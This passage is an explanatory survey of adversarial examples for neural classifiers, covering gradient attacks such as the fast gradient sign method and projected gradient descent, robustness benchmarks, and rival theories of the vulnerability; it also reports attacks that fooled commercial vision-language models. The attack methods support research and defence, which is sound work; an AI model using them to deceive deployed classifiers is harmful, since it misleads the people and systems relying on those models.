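# Why neural classifiers are vulnerable to adversarial examples, and whether the explanation holds for recurrent networks

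## What adversarial examples are and what an explanation must account for

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning classifier gets it wrong, though a person would not. For example, an attacker can shift the colour values of a photograph's pixels by amounts too small to notice, and a neural network that labelled the original correctly gives the altered copy a different label, often with near certainty. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) first reported this in deep networks. Researchers can now reduce the weakness, with some drawbacks, but they can't remove it, and they still disagree about its cause.

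### Classifiers and the search for a bad input

A classifier takes an input $x$ and returns a probability $p(y|x)$ for each label $y$ on a fixed list. The label with the highest probability is the classifier's answer, and that probability is its confidence. For an image, $x$ is a list of pixel values, usually scaled from 0 to 1. The list is long even when the image is small. CIFAR-10, a standard test collection of photographs in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck, has images of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers per image. An image from ImageNet, a far larger collection with a thousand classes, is usually represented by 150,528 numbers.

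Szegedy and colleagues treated the attack as a search. Take an image $x$ and pick a wrong label $l$. Then look for the smallest change $r$ that makes the classifier $f$ answer $l$:

$$\text{minimise } \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r)=l \ \text{ and } \ x+r\in[0,1]^m$$

The last condition keeps each of the $m$ pixel values in its legal range, so that the result is still an image. Solving this problem exactly is hard, so they approximated the solution with a general-purpose optimiser. They took randomly chosen pictures that AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, had labelled correctly, and altered them so that it labelled them all "ostrich". The average distortion was about 0.0065.

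Most later work instead limits the size of the change in advance and asks whether any change within that limit alters the classifier's answer. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) count a perturbation $\delta$ as successful if the classifier's answer for $x+\delta$ is wrong and the size of $\delta$ is no more than a fixed number $\epsilon$, called the perturbation budget. The size is measured by a norm, written $\|\delta\|$. The most common choice is the maximum norm, written $\ell_\infty$, which counts only the largest change to any single pixel value. The usual budget on CIFAR-10 is 8/255. Image files store each colour value as one of 256 levels, so the attacker may change every value in the picture by up to eight levels, or about 3% of the range.

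A second kind of failure, the fooling image, doesn't require an original picture. It is an image that no person would recognise but that a classifier assigns to some class with high confidence. Salvatore and colleagues make such images by starting from random noise and adjusting the pixels until the probability of, say, "cat" passes 0.9. The result can still look like noise. They call the set of all inputs that a network assigns to a class with high confidence the network's perceptual manifold for that class, so the manifold for "cat" includes this noise as well as photographs of cats.

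### Gradient attacks

An attacker who can adjust 3,072 numbers can use a method from ordinary training to decide which to raise and which to lower. To train a network, a programmer computes a loss, a number that grows as the answer gets worse, and then its gradient, which shows how to change the network's weights to reduce the loss. The attacker keeps the weights fixed, computes the gradient with respect to the input, and changes the input to increase the loss.

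Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, reduced this to a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

$$\eta=\epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

Here $J$ is the loss, $\theta$ the weights and $y$ the correct label. The method keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, so every pixel value moves by the full budget in whichever direction increases the loss. The idea came from their argument that networks respond almost linearly to their inputs. A budget of 0.007 was enough to change the prediction of GoogLeNet, a large ImageNet classifier. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they allowed a much larger budget of 0.25, which makes the changes visible but leaves the digits easy to read. One of their networks then misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

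One step can miss, because the loss does not really rise in a straight line. Projected gradient descent repeats the step and corrects as it goes:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^t+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x^t),y))\big)$$

The attacker starts at a random point within the budget and takes a small signed step of size $\alpha$. The projection $\Pi$ moves any pixel value outside the budget back to its edge, and the attacker clips all values to the range from 0 to 1. They then recompute the gradient and take another step. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) takes twenty steps from each of several random starting points and keeps the worst outcome for each image.

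The main defence, adversarial training, uses the same attack. The programmer attacks the network as it learns and trains it on the altered inputs. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, attack every training image with ten steps of 2/255, within the budget of 8/255. Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier trained a network with their one-step method, which cut the error on attacked digits from 89.4% to 17.9%.

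### The facts to explain

The changes that produce adversarial examples are famously tiny. This would not be very puzzling if only borderline inputs were vulnerable, since every classifier has some that a small change will tip into another class. But Szegedy and colleagues found a close adversarial example for every sample they tried, on every network they studied. An explanation therefore has to account for why nearly every ordinary input is very close to one that the network misclassifies.

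An explanation must also account for why random noise is so much less likely than an adversarial change to cause an error. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to MNIST digits with a standard deviation of 1, equal to the whole range from black to white. A person could hardly read the results, yet the classifier still got 51% of them right. Adversarial changes about one sixteenth that size reduced its accuracy to zero. Training on noisy images also gives little protection. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on digits with each pixel randomly shifted up or down by the maximum allowed for an adversarial change, it still misclassified 86.2% of adversarial examples.

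Adversarial examples also tend to transfer, meaning that an example made against one model fools another. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images into two halves with no image in common and trained a network on each. At the smallest distortion that fooled the first network, the second misclassified only 5.9% of the altered images, compared with 2.4% for random noise of about the same size. When they increased the distortion to 0.1, the second network's error rose to 43%, while noise of that size still caused only 2.7%. Because many of the images made to fool one network also fooled the other, the vulnerability is hard to attribute to the accidents of one training run.

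However, adversarial perturbations don't always transfer between networks. *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (2021) compared vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and relate them to one another, with ResNets, an older design that slides small filters across the image. Perturbations made on either kind of network failed to fool the other. An explanation in which all networks share exactly the same flaw would wrongly predict that these perturbations transfer.

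Finally, an explanation must also account for fooling images, such as static that a classifier labels as a cat. They are easy to forget, and a theory of why a photograph of a dog lies close to "cat" may not explain them.

### Measuring robustness, and where it stands in 2026

A classifier's robust accuracy is, ideally, the share of test inputs it classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Researchers can't check every perturbation, so they run the strongest attacks they have and measure the share of inputs the classifier still gets right. As Salvatore and colleagues point out, this gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, because an untried attack may be stronger.

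The bound can be far from the true value. Some defences make the gradient flat or erratic without moving the misclassified inputs any further away. A gradient attack then stalls and the defence looks strong, a measurement failure that researchers call gradient masking. One remedy is an adaptive attack, which a researcher designs with full knowledge of the defence. Another is AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no manual tuning. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists them: two automated versions of projected gradient descent, a method that looks for the nearest boundary between classes, and Square Attack, which uses no gradients, so gradient masking does not affect it.

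*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues) is a public ranking based on this battery. It excludes defences that use randomness, have gradients that are generally zero or run an optimisation loop inside the classifier, since these often obstruct the attack without making the model much more robust. It also accepts results from stronger attacks, which can lower a model's score. For example, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports an AutoAttack score of 75.28% on CIFAR-10 for MeanSparse, a method that filters the internal features of an already trained network. The ranking's list of best known values has the same model at 73.10%.

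As of May 2026, the best CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench was a network from Bartoldson and colleagues, with 73.71% robust accuracy against perturbations of up to 8/255. The best ImageNet entry had 59.68% against perturbations of up to 4/255. An ordinarily trained network in the same tables classifies 94.78% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly but 0.00% under attack, and its ImageNet counterpart also falls to zero. Outside the ranking, Wu, Song and colleagues reached 74.97% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*. Bunzel found that robust models were less accurate on clean images than ordinary models of the same or a similar design, by an average of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet.

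The 73.71% is better compared with human accuracy than with 100%. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the attacked images that had fooled their best network, and estimated from this small study that human accuracy would also level off near 90%. In roughly one case in ten, the attack had changed what the picture looked like, so the old label no longer fitted and the image was not properly an adversarial example. The remaining gap is still large, and more computing power will not easily close it. The researchers project that matching people by scale alone would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end chips.

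Newer and much larger systems are still vulnerable, including vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows the responses of GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to altered images submitted through their ordinary web pages. All three described an altered panda as a dog, and an altered pizza in terms of elephants. These examples were selected, so they show that such an attack can work but not how often it does. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) reports success rates for small open models. Attacks aimed at a particular wrong description succeeded more than 45% of the time on Granite-Vision at the larger budgets, but only about 2% of the time on Phi-3.5-Vision. The lower rate may mean that Phi-3.5-Vision is robust, or that the attack suits it badly.

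### Two other kinds of model, and what is in dispute

The classifiers described so far are discriminative: they learn $p(y|x)$ directly and never estimate how likely the input itself is. Since their probabilities must add up to one, even pure static has to receive some label. A generative classifier takes a longer route. It learns a model of the inputs of each class, $p(x|y)$, and turns that into a classifier by Bayes' rule:

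$$p(y|x)=\frac{p(x|y)\,p(y)}{\sum_{y'}p(x|y')\,p(y')}$$

The term $p(y)$ is how common the class is. The denominator is the probability of the input under the whole model, which in principle should be very small for static.

A recurrent network differs in another respect. It reads a sequence, such as the words of a sentence or the samples of a sound recording, one step at a time, and carries a state $h$ from each step to the next:

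$$h_t=\tanh(W h_{t-1}+U x_t+b)$$

The weights $W$, $U$ and $b$ are the same at every step, and the classifier typically computes its output from the final state. The LSTM (long short-term memory) adds a separate memory cell, with learned gates that control how much of it to keep, overwrite and pass on. State-space models such as Mamba, a more recent family, update the state by a linear rule and apply nonlinear operations outside that update.

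The oldest dispute is over what causes the vulnerability. One early answer is that a classifier learns the details that separate its classes rather than the features typical of each. Rival explanations are that it relies on real but fragile patterns in the data, or that many small effects add up over thousands of pixels. If the early answer is right, a generative classifier should resist attack better, because it has to model what is typical of each class, but whether it does is a second open question. A third is whether any of these explanations applies to recurrent networks. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues listed LSTMs among the designs they thought too linear to resist attack, and one can write out a recurrent network as an ordinary layered one with a copy of its weights for each step. But a successful attack on an LSTM shows only that it can be fooled, and it takes separate evidence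 to show that it fails for the same reason as an image classifier.

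## The view that classifiers learn what separates classes, not what is typical of them

Ordinary training scores a classifier only on the labels it gives. Once a network has found a detail that separates starfish from every other class, learning how many arms a starfish has or how they join would improve its score little. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, used this to explain why networks confidently label images that no person would recognise. On their account, a network learns discriminative features, the details that tell one class from the others, and may never learn what a typical member of the class looks like.

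### Why telling classes apart can be enough

For two classes A and B, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{p(A|x)}{p(B|x)}=\frac{p(x|A)}{p(x|B)}\cdot\frac{p(A)}{p(B)}$$

Only the ratio of the likelihoods under classes A and B matters, so anything the classes have in common cancels out. Suppose starfish and baseballs are equally common, and a patch of static is extremely unlikely as a photograph of a starfish but a hundred times less likely as a photograph of a baseball. A perfect discriminative classifier choosing between the two would then answer "starfish" with 99% confidence. A real network is even less constrained, because its training images contain no static and so training never corrects its answers there.

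A classifier divides the whole space of possible images among its classes, but real digits and photographs occupy a very small part of that space. The region assigned to a class can therefore be far larger than the part its real members occupy. Nguyen and colleagues pointed out that an image deep inside a class's region, far from any boundary, can get high confidence without being anywhere near a real example.

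In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues described this as part of a wider pattern. They defined a shortcut as a decision rule that works on test data from the same source as the training data but fails on data that differ in some way. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, with the stars always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but no better than guessing when they broke the link between shape and position. Either shape or position was enough to classify the training pictures, and the network had learned position.

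The same thing happens with real data. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia detector that had learned to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, for example by a metal token on the scan, and combined this with that hospital's pneumonia rate. They also show a picture of a cat with the texture of elephant skin, which standard networks label as an elephant. Texture is a real property of elephants and is often enough to identify them in ordinary photographs, but the networks treat it as sufficient even when the animal has the shape of a cat.

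Geirhos and colleagues regard adversarial examples as at least partly a consequence of shortcut learning, and it seems to be only part of the explanation. Reliance on a few details explains why an attacker can leave the rest of the picture alone, but not why changing those details takes only 3% of the colour range. Grass is a shortcut for "cow", for example, but an attacker can't remove a field of grass with invisible changes. The view therefore explains fooling images much better than adversarial examples, because fooling images can differ from a photograph by any amount.

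### Images evolved to fool a classifier

Nguyen and colleagues tested LeNet, which misclassified only 0.94% of MNIST digits, and AlexNet, trained on ImageNet. They made most of their images with an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps the highest-scoring image found so far for each class. It picks one of these images at random, alters it randomly, and runs the network on the result. If the new image scores higher for any class than that class's current image, it replaces that image.

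Nguyen and colleagues ran the algorithm with two ways of describing an image. In the first, each pixel value could change independently, which produces static. In the second, a small evolving network computed each pixel's colour from its position, which tends to produce symmetrical and repeating patterns. People had already used the second method on the website Picbreeder to breed recognisable pictures, and AlexNet often labelled those pictures sensibly. The algorithm could therefore have produced recognisable images, and the researchers had hoped it would.

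On MNIST, they got unrecognisable images instead, and with either method the median confidence after 200 rounds of evolution was 99.99%. On ImageNet, which was harder, pixel noise reached a median of only 21.59% after 20,000 rounds, though some images passed 99%, covering 45 of the thousand classes. Patterned images reached a median of 88.11% after 5,000 rounds, while AlexNet's median confidence on the real photographs it labelled correctly was 86.7%. The researchers also used gradient ascent instead of evolution, starting from a nearly blank image, and again obtained mostly unrecognisable images with 99.99% confidence.

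The patterned images are the best evidence that discriminative features are responsible. The "starfish" had the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, the "baseball" had red stitching on white, and the "remote control" had a grid of buttons. Images for the digit 1 tended to have vertical bars, and images for 2 a horizontal bar in the lower half. Separate runs found different patterns for the same class, as expected if any one of several details was enough. But this evidence depends on a person looking at the picture and knowing the label, so it is weak evidence about the static images, where people can't see any such detail.

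Many of the patterns repeated one element. To test whether this mattered, Nguyen and colleagues removed some of the copies by hand, and in many images the network's confidence fell slightly. They argued that a network that had learned the overall structure of objects should become less confident when an image contains a dozen pairs of fox ears, since photographs hardly ever do, whereas theirs became slightly more confident with each pair. This is good evidence that the network had not learned global structure, but weaker evidence that it had learned discriminative features in particular, since any network that adds up local evidence would behave the same way.

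Dogs and cats were the hardest classes to fake. ImageNet contains many breeds, so an image meant to pass as a "Japanese spaniel" has to score high for that breed and low for "Blenheim spaniel", and a crude detail that separates dogs from trucks is not enough. The discriminative view predicts this difficulty. But ImageNet also has more pictures of dogs and cats in total than of most other things, and Nguyen and colleagues could not rule out that the extra data made the network harder to fool.

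If the details belong to the classes and not to one network, fooling images should transfer. They did, up to a point:

| Networks compared | Images given the same label by both |
|---|---|
| Two ImageNet networks, same design, different random start | 64.4% |
| Two MNIST networks, same design, different random start | 46.0% |
| Evolved on GoogLeNet, shown to AlexNet | 20.7% |
| Evolved on AlexNet, shown to GoogLeNet | 17.3% |

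With a thousand classes, chance agreement would be about 0.1%, so even the lowest figure is substantial. Confidence transferred less well, and only 6.1% of the ImageNet images in the first row got the same label with more than 99% confidence from both networks. Many images apparently exploited something the networks shared, but reached very high confidence by also exploiting peculiarities of one network. Averaging three networks of different designs did not stop the attack, and the algorithm still found images with at least 90% confidence for 231 classes.

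Retraining MNIST networks on fooling images did not stop new images from fooling them. Nguyen and colleagues added an extra class for fooling images, retrained the network, evolved new images to fool it, and added those too. They repeated this until they had a series of fifteen networks, by which time the extra class made up about a quarter of the training set. The median confidence for new fooling images fell to 72.52% for one intermediate network but was 99.15% for the last.

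On ImageNet, a single round of retraining cut the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%. But when Nguyen and colleagues gave the retrained network 70 Picbreeder pictures chosen to be recognisable, it classified 45 of them as fooling images, because it had learned to spot the style of the image generator. The discriminative view would predict this too, since the extra class only gives the network one more class to distinguish. The researchers thought a generative model might do better.

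### How much of the object a classifier can disregard

Fooling images contain a few of the right details and little else. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) instead asked, in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, how much of a real object one can change without affecting the classifier's output at all.

Jacobsen and colleagues built a network that can run backwards as well as forwards. It turns an image's pixel values into a list of numbers of the same length, from which the image can be recovered exactly. For ImageNet, the first thousand numbers are the class scores, which determine the classifier's answer, and the remaining 150,000 or so have no effect on it. They combined the class scores from one image with the remaining numbers from another and ran the network backwards. The resulting image looked like the second, but the network gave it exactly the same thousand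 probabilities as the first. One could pair almost any image with any set of scores this way. The network's error on ImageNet was 29.5%, compared with 30.4% for a standard ResNet-18. A gradient-based version of the attack produced approximately the same failure in a conventional ResNet-152.

Jacobsen and colleagues call this excessive invariance: the output stays the same while the object in the picture changes. They trace it to the usual training loss, cross-entropy. Write $z_s$ for the class scores, $z_n$ for the remaining numbers and $I$ for mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Since the network loses nothing,

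$$I(y;x)=I(y;z_s)+I(y;z_n|z_s)$$

Training increases the first term on the right, the information about the label in the scores. Once the scores are enough to predict the label, the second term falls to zero. But $z_n$ may still contain much of the same information about the label as the scores, and cross-entropy does not encourage the classifier to use it. On MNIST, the unused numbers in $z_n$ contained a full description of the digit, and a separate classifier given only $z_n$ was more accurate than the original one.

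This redundancy becomes a problem when the detail the classifier relies on disappears. Jacobsen and colleagues added a single pixel to each MNIST training image, whose position revealed the digit. A ResNet trained on these images made no errors. When they removed the pixel from the test images, its error rose to 73.8%, although the digit was still clearly visible. In another version, they put a different background texture behind each digit and shuffled the textures at test time, which raised the error to 87.8%.

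They also tried to fix the loss. They trained a second classifier to predict the label from $z_n$ and trained the network to make those predictions fail, so that information about the label has to move into the scores. In their reversible network this cut the error from 57.1% to 34.7% when the pixel was missing, and from 73.7% to 60.0% when the textures were shuffled.

These experiments demonstrate the mechanism that the discriminative view relies on, but under favourable conditions, since real images seldom contain one pixel that predicts the class perfectly. The connection with adversarial examples is looser than the paper's title suggests. An adversarial example changes the classifier's output without changing the object, whereas excessive invariance leaves the output the same when the object changes. Jacobsen and colleagues point out that one misclassified image can be an example of either,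 depending on which original we compare it with. That is true if the changes can be any size, but it doesn't explain why a small change is enough to alter the output. They also did not measure whether the new loss improves robust accuracy within a perturbation budget.

### How far a class's region extends

Much later, researchers connected oversized regions to small perturbations. If the region for "cat" fills nearly all of image space, every picture of a dog must lie close to it. Salvatore and colleagues set out to measure how much of the space these regions, called perceptual manifolds, take up.

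They collected samples of each region with the method described earlier, which starts from random noise and stops once the network's confidence passes 0.9. They then computed the participation ratio of the samples, which counts the directions in which they vary substantially:

$$d_{PR}=\frac{\big(\sum_j\lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}$$

Each $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the samples along one of their principal directions. If the samples vary equally in all 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10's image space, the ratio is 3,072, and if they lie along a line, it is 1.

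The participation ratio was about 3,060 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, which had no robust accuracy, and about 10 for the real photographs of a class. A second estimate, based on each sample's distances to its two nearest neighbours, was at least 500 for the network and about 20 for photographs. On ImageNet, the participation ratio was above 130,000 out of 150,528 for an ordinary ResNet-50 and about 20 for photographs.

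Salvatore and colleagues also examined CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a caption. They counted an image as a match if it scored above 0.6, about twice what a real photograph gets for a simple caption such as "an image of a cat". The participation ratio was above 135,000 for captions like "a photo of a bedroom", and just as high for a caption of random letters, "kjdbfkw hsafj asjf gjkbg". This is a problem for the discriminative view, because CLIP can hardly have learned which details separate that string from other captions. A class can therefore have an enormous region without any such learning.

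To show why dimension should matter, they worked out a simple case. Let the region be an ellipsoid with $d$ dimensions, placed at random in a space of $D$ dimensions. The expected squared distance from a random image to it is roughly

$$\frac{D-d}{6}+\max\Big\{0,\sqrt{d/6}-R_{\text{eff}}\Big\}^2$$

where $R_{\text{eff}}$ is the typical radius of the ellipsoid. Each direction that the ellipsoid lacks adds one sixth to the squared distance on average, so the distance shrinks as $d$ grows. With CIFAR-10's dimensions, the squared distance falls from about 500 for a thin region to about 50 for one that extends in every direction. But the usual budget of 8/255 allows a squared distance of only about 3. The model explains why distance should fall with dimension, and stops well short of the distances at which attacks succeed.

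They then compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks of differing robustness. More robust networks had regions of lower dimension that lay farther from random noise. Even in the most robust networks, the regions had a participation ratio of about 250, compared with 10 for photographs. A smaller comparison on ImageNet showed the same trend.

The trend is a correlation, because nobody lowered the dimension of a network's regions while holding everything else fixed. Adversarial training, the usual source of robustness, could easily reduce the dimension as a side effect. The sampling method raises a more serious doubt. The search starts from uniform noise, which has a participation ratio very close to 3,072. If the search has to alter the noise only slightly before the confidence passes 0.9, the finished samples are still mostly noise and will score close to 3,072 whatever the shape of the region. A high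 measured dimension may then show little more than that the region was near the starting noise, and the method itself would partly create the link between dimension and distance.

As a control, Salvatore and colleagues repeated the search for the class "truck" starting from photographs instead of noise. The distances closely tracked those from noise and were slightly shorter, so the nearness of the regions is not an artefact of starting from noise. However, they did not report the dimension of samples that began as photographs.

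The confidence threshold also favours their hypothesis. Robust networks usually give only 60 to 70% confidence to the test images they classify correctly, while ordinary networks often give 95% or more, so a threshold of 0.9 is much harder for a robust network to reach. Raising the threshold can only shrink a region and move it farther away, so some of the difference between networks may come from the threshold. The researchers used 0.9 on CIFAR-10 and 0.8 on ImageNet, and did not report comparing different thresholds on the same network.

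Comparing 3,060 with 10 overstates even the contrast with photographs. Anyone would still recognize a cat behind faint static, so the set of images that people would accept also extends some way in every pixel direction. The photographs in a dataset are only a sparse sample of that set.

The measurements do show that an ordinary network's regions lie very close to almost any image, but that nearly restates the fact that needs explaining. The samples are more informative. They look like static for most networks, but for the most robust ones, a few classes with the lowest dimensions, such as horse, dog and deer, gave recognisable animals, even though the search started from noise. In those cases, a network that resists small perturbations also has regions that contain more of what is typical of the class, as one would expect from the discriminative view.

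### From features to prototypes

A stronger test would change how a classifier represents its classes without changing its accuracy. Krotov and Hopfield (2017) came close to this in *Dense Associative Memory is Robust to Adversarial Inputs*. Their model is an associative memory, a network that stores patterns and compares new inputs with them. Such networks often run for many steps until their output stops changing, but Krotov and Hopfield used theirs as an ordinary classifier that produces its output in one pass.

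The model has 2,000 stored patterns, all learned in training. A first-order approximation to its score for class $\alpha$ is

$$Y_\alpha\approx\tanh\Big[c\sum_{\mu}\xi^\mu_\alpha\,(\xi^\mu\cdot v)^{\,n-1}\Big]$$

Here $v$ is the image, $\xi^\mu\cdot v$ measures how well it matches stored pattern $\mu$, $\xi^\mu_\alpha$ is that pattern's weight for the class, and $c$ is a constant. Negative matches contribute nothing. The important parameter is the power $n$, which controls how much influence weaker matches have. Suppose one pattern matches the image perfectly and another matches it 80% as well. The second pattern has 80% as much influence as the first when $n=2$, but only about 1/650 as much when $n=30$, since $0.8^{29}\approx0.0015$.

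As a result, when $n$ is small, many patterns contribute to each answer, and training turns them into features, which are fragments that help to recognise several different digits. When $n$ is large, the best-matching pattern almost entirely determines the answer, and most stored patterns become prototypes, each resembling a whole digit. Psychologists also use the term "prototype" for human categories. *Prototype Analysis in Hopfield Networks with Hebbian Learning* (McAlister, Robins and Szymanski, 2024) describes Rosch's 1973 finding that people can pick out the most representative member of a category.

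Krotov and Hopfield trained versions with $n$ equal to 2, 3, 20 and 30 on MNIST. All four misclassified between 1.4% and 1.8% of the test digits, so the change of representation hardly affected accuracy, but it had a large effect on attacks. When Krotov and Hopfield started from noise and followed the gradient towards each digit, the versions with low $n$ produced speckled fooling images, and the versions with $n=20$ and $n=30$ produced plausible handwritten digits. When they altered a real digit just enough to reach the boundary with another class, a little speckle was enough for the low-$n$ versions. At $n=30$ the result looked like two digits merged, or like one digit with another faintly on top, and a person might also hesitate to classify it.

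They also tested versions of the model on attack images made against other versions. The $n=30$ model correctly classified 97% of the adversarial examples made against the $n=2$ and $n=3$ models. Its average confidence on the fooling images made against those models was about 10%, which is chance level for ten classes.

Fooling images disappeared when the model stored whole typical digits, as the discriminative view predicts. But every version was trained on the same task, giving the right labels, and none was a generative model. This undermines the view's other claim, that training to tell classes apart forces a network to learn only discriminative features. The network's design also affects what it learns.

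It remains unclear how robust the prototype model is. It misclassified about 99% of the attack images made against it. This is weaker evidence of vulnerability than it seems, because Krotov and Hopfield continued each attack until the label changed, however large the alteration, and many of the resulting images no longer looked clearly like the original digit. But because they set no perturbation budget, there is no robust accuracy to compare with other defences. Resisting attacks made for a different model is also a much easier test than resisting an adaptive attack. All of the experiments used MNIST, on which a stored prototype can cover many ways of writing a 7, and it is far from clear that a few thousand prototypes could do the same for photographs of dogs. Dehghani (2026), in *Memory as an Energy Landscape*, warns against assuming that any network with steep activation functions would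 be robust. Krotov and Hopfield had tried such functions in ordinary networks, which became more robust but remained less robust than the associative memory.

In *Explaining Machine Learning and Memorization with Statistical Mechanics*, Thériault (2026) gives a mathematical account of why prototypes help. A "teacher" network produces many noisy examples from one hidden pattern. A "student" network stores these examples and has to restore a damaged copy of the hidden pattern. The stored examples represent a trained network's weights, and the damaged copy represents a test image.

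In the feature regime, each example on its own has almost nothing in common with the hidden pattern, and the student can restore the pattern only because a very large number of examples jointly favour it. An attacker takes one example and copies a fraction $\varepsilon$ of its entries into the test input. The untouched entries pull the student towards the right pattern with a strength proportional to $\eta\alpha(1-\varepsilon)^{n-1}$, where $\alpha$ grows with the number of examples and $\eta$ depends on how noisy they are. The copied entries pull it towards the single example with a strength proportional to $\varepsilon^{n-1}$. The attack fails as long as the first pull is stronger, which gives a largest tolerable attack of

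$$\varepsilon^*=\frac{(\eta\alpha)^{1/(n-1)}}{1+(\eta\alpha)^{1/(n-1)}}$$

For instance, with $n=4$ and $\eta\alpha=1/27$, the student withstands changes to 25% of the entries, and with $\eta\alpha=1$ it withstands changes to 50%. Simulations with $n=4$ agreed well with the formula. Random changes of the same size have almost no effect in a large network, which matches the observation that noise is much less harmful than an attack.

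In the prototype regime, an attacker can still push the student towards a stored example, but every example resembles the hidden pattern so closely that it is a correct answer. This fits Krotov and Hopfield's finding that attacks on their high-$n$ models produced recognisable digits. The fit is only an analogy, because Thériault's student settles over many updates, whereas Krotov and Hopfield's classifier answers in one. Thériault's teacher also has only one pattern, so his theory describes how an attack can prevent the right answer, but it has no second class that the input could be mistaken for. He notes that a fuller account of misclassification would need a teacher with at least two patterns.

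## The view that classifiers use real but fragile patterns in the data

Nguyen and colleagues regarded reliance on discriminative features as a shortcoming, because a network that relies on a few features never learns the rest of the object. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued that these features are better evidence than they appear. On their account, photographs contain faint patterns that people don't use but that predict the label both in the training set and on new pictures. Ordinary training optimizes only for accuracy, so a network learns these patterns along with ears and tails. Because the patterns are faint, an attacker can reverse them with an equally faint change.

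### Useful and robustly useful features

Take two classes, with labels $y=+1$ and $y=-1$. Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry it looks, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. A feature is $\rho$-useful, for some $\rho>0$, if it correlates with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[y\cdot f(x)\big]\ge\rho$$

It is $\gamma$-robustly useful, for some $\gamma>0$, if the correlation survives the worst perturbation $\delta$ in the allowed set $\Delta(x)$:

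$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)}y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma$$

A non-robust feature predicts the label on ordinary images, but an attacker can reverse that correlation by changing the image within the allowed budget.

In this framework, a classifier computes a weighted sum of its features and predicts a class from the sign of the sum. Ordinary training gives weight to any useful feature, whether robust or fragile. Under adversarial training, relying on a fragile feature hurts the classifier's performance.

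### One reliable feature and many weak ones

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, had already described an artificial task in which every highly accurate classifier is fragile. The label is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The first feature matches it with probability $p$, say 95%. Each of the other $d$ features is a noisy number that leans only slightly towards the label:

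$$x_1=\begin{cases}+y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases}\qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal{N}(\eta y,1)$$

Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and $\eta=0.03$. The sign of any one of them matches the label only 51.2% of the time. But their average has mean $0.03y$ and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{10{,}000}=0.01$, so its mean is three standard deviations on the correct side of zero. The sign of the average matches the label 99.9% of the time, which is much better than the reliable feature.

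If an attacker shifts every weak feature by 0.06 against the label, the mean of their average moves from $0.03y$ to $-0.03y$, and accuracy falls to 0.1%. A shift of 0.06 is small compared with the noise in any single weak feature. The first feature is $+1$ or $-1$, so the same shift can't change its sign.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that no cleverer classifier can avoid the problem. If a classifier errs on at most a share $e$ of ordinary inputs, its robust accuracy against shifts of $2\eta$ is at most

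$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,e$$

With $p=0.95$ the factor is 19, so a classifier with 99% accuracy on ordinary inputs has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%. This is because attacking an input labelled $+1$ makes its weak features point to $-1$, while in 95% of cases its first feature still points to $+1$. Ordinary inputs labelled $-1$ show the same combination 5% of the time, when their first feature is wrong. A classifier that labels the combination $-1$ gets these ordinary inputs right but has to get the attacked ones wrong, and the combination is 19 times as common among attacked inputs.

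Learning more about each class would not make the classifier in this example safer, though Nguyen and colleagues' explanation suggests it would. The weak features are real evidence of the class and typical of it, so a classifier with unlimited data would still rely on them, as would a generative classifier that had learned both classes exactly. The classifier becomes robust only if it is trained for a different objective. For slightly stronger weak features ($\eta$ of at least 0.04 in this example), Tsipras and colleagues proved that adversarial training leads a linear classifier to 95% accuracy with or without an attack. Ordinary training leads to more than 99% accuracy without an attack and less than 1% with one.

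### Rebuilding the training set

The task shows that useful but fragile features are possible, but not that photographs contain them. Nobody can list the features in a photograph, so Ilyas and colleagues used trained networks to identify them. The last layer before a network's answer turns the image into a list of numbers, and they treated these numbers as the features the network uses.

To build their "robust" training set, they first trained a network adversarially on CIFAR-10. For each training image $x$, they then picked another training image at random and adjusted its pixels for 1,000 steps, until the robust network's features for it nearly matched those for $x$:

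$$\min_{x_r}\|g(x_r)-g(x)\|_2$$

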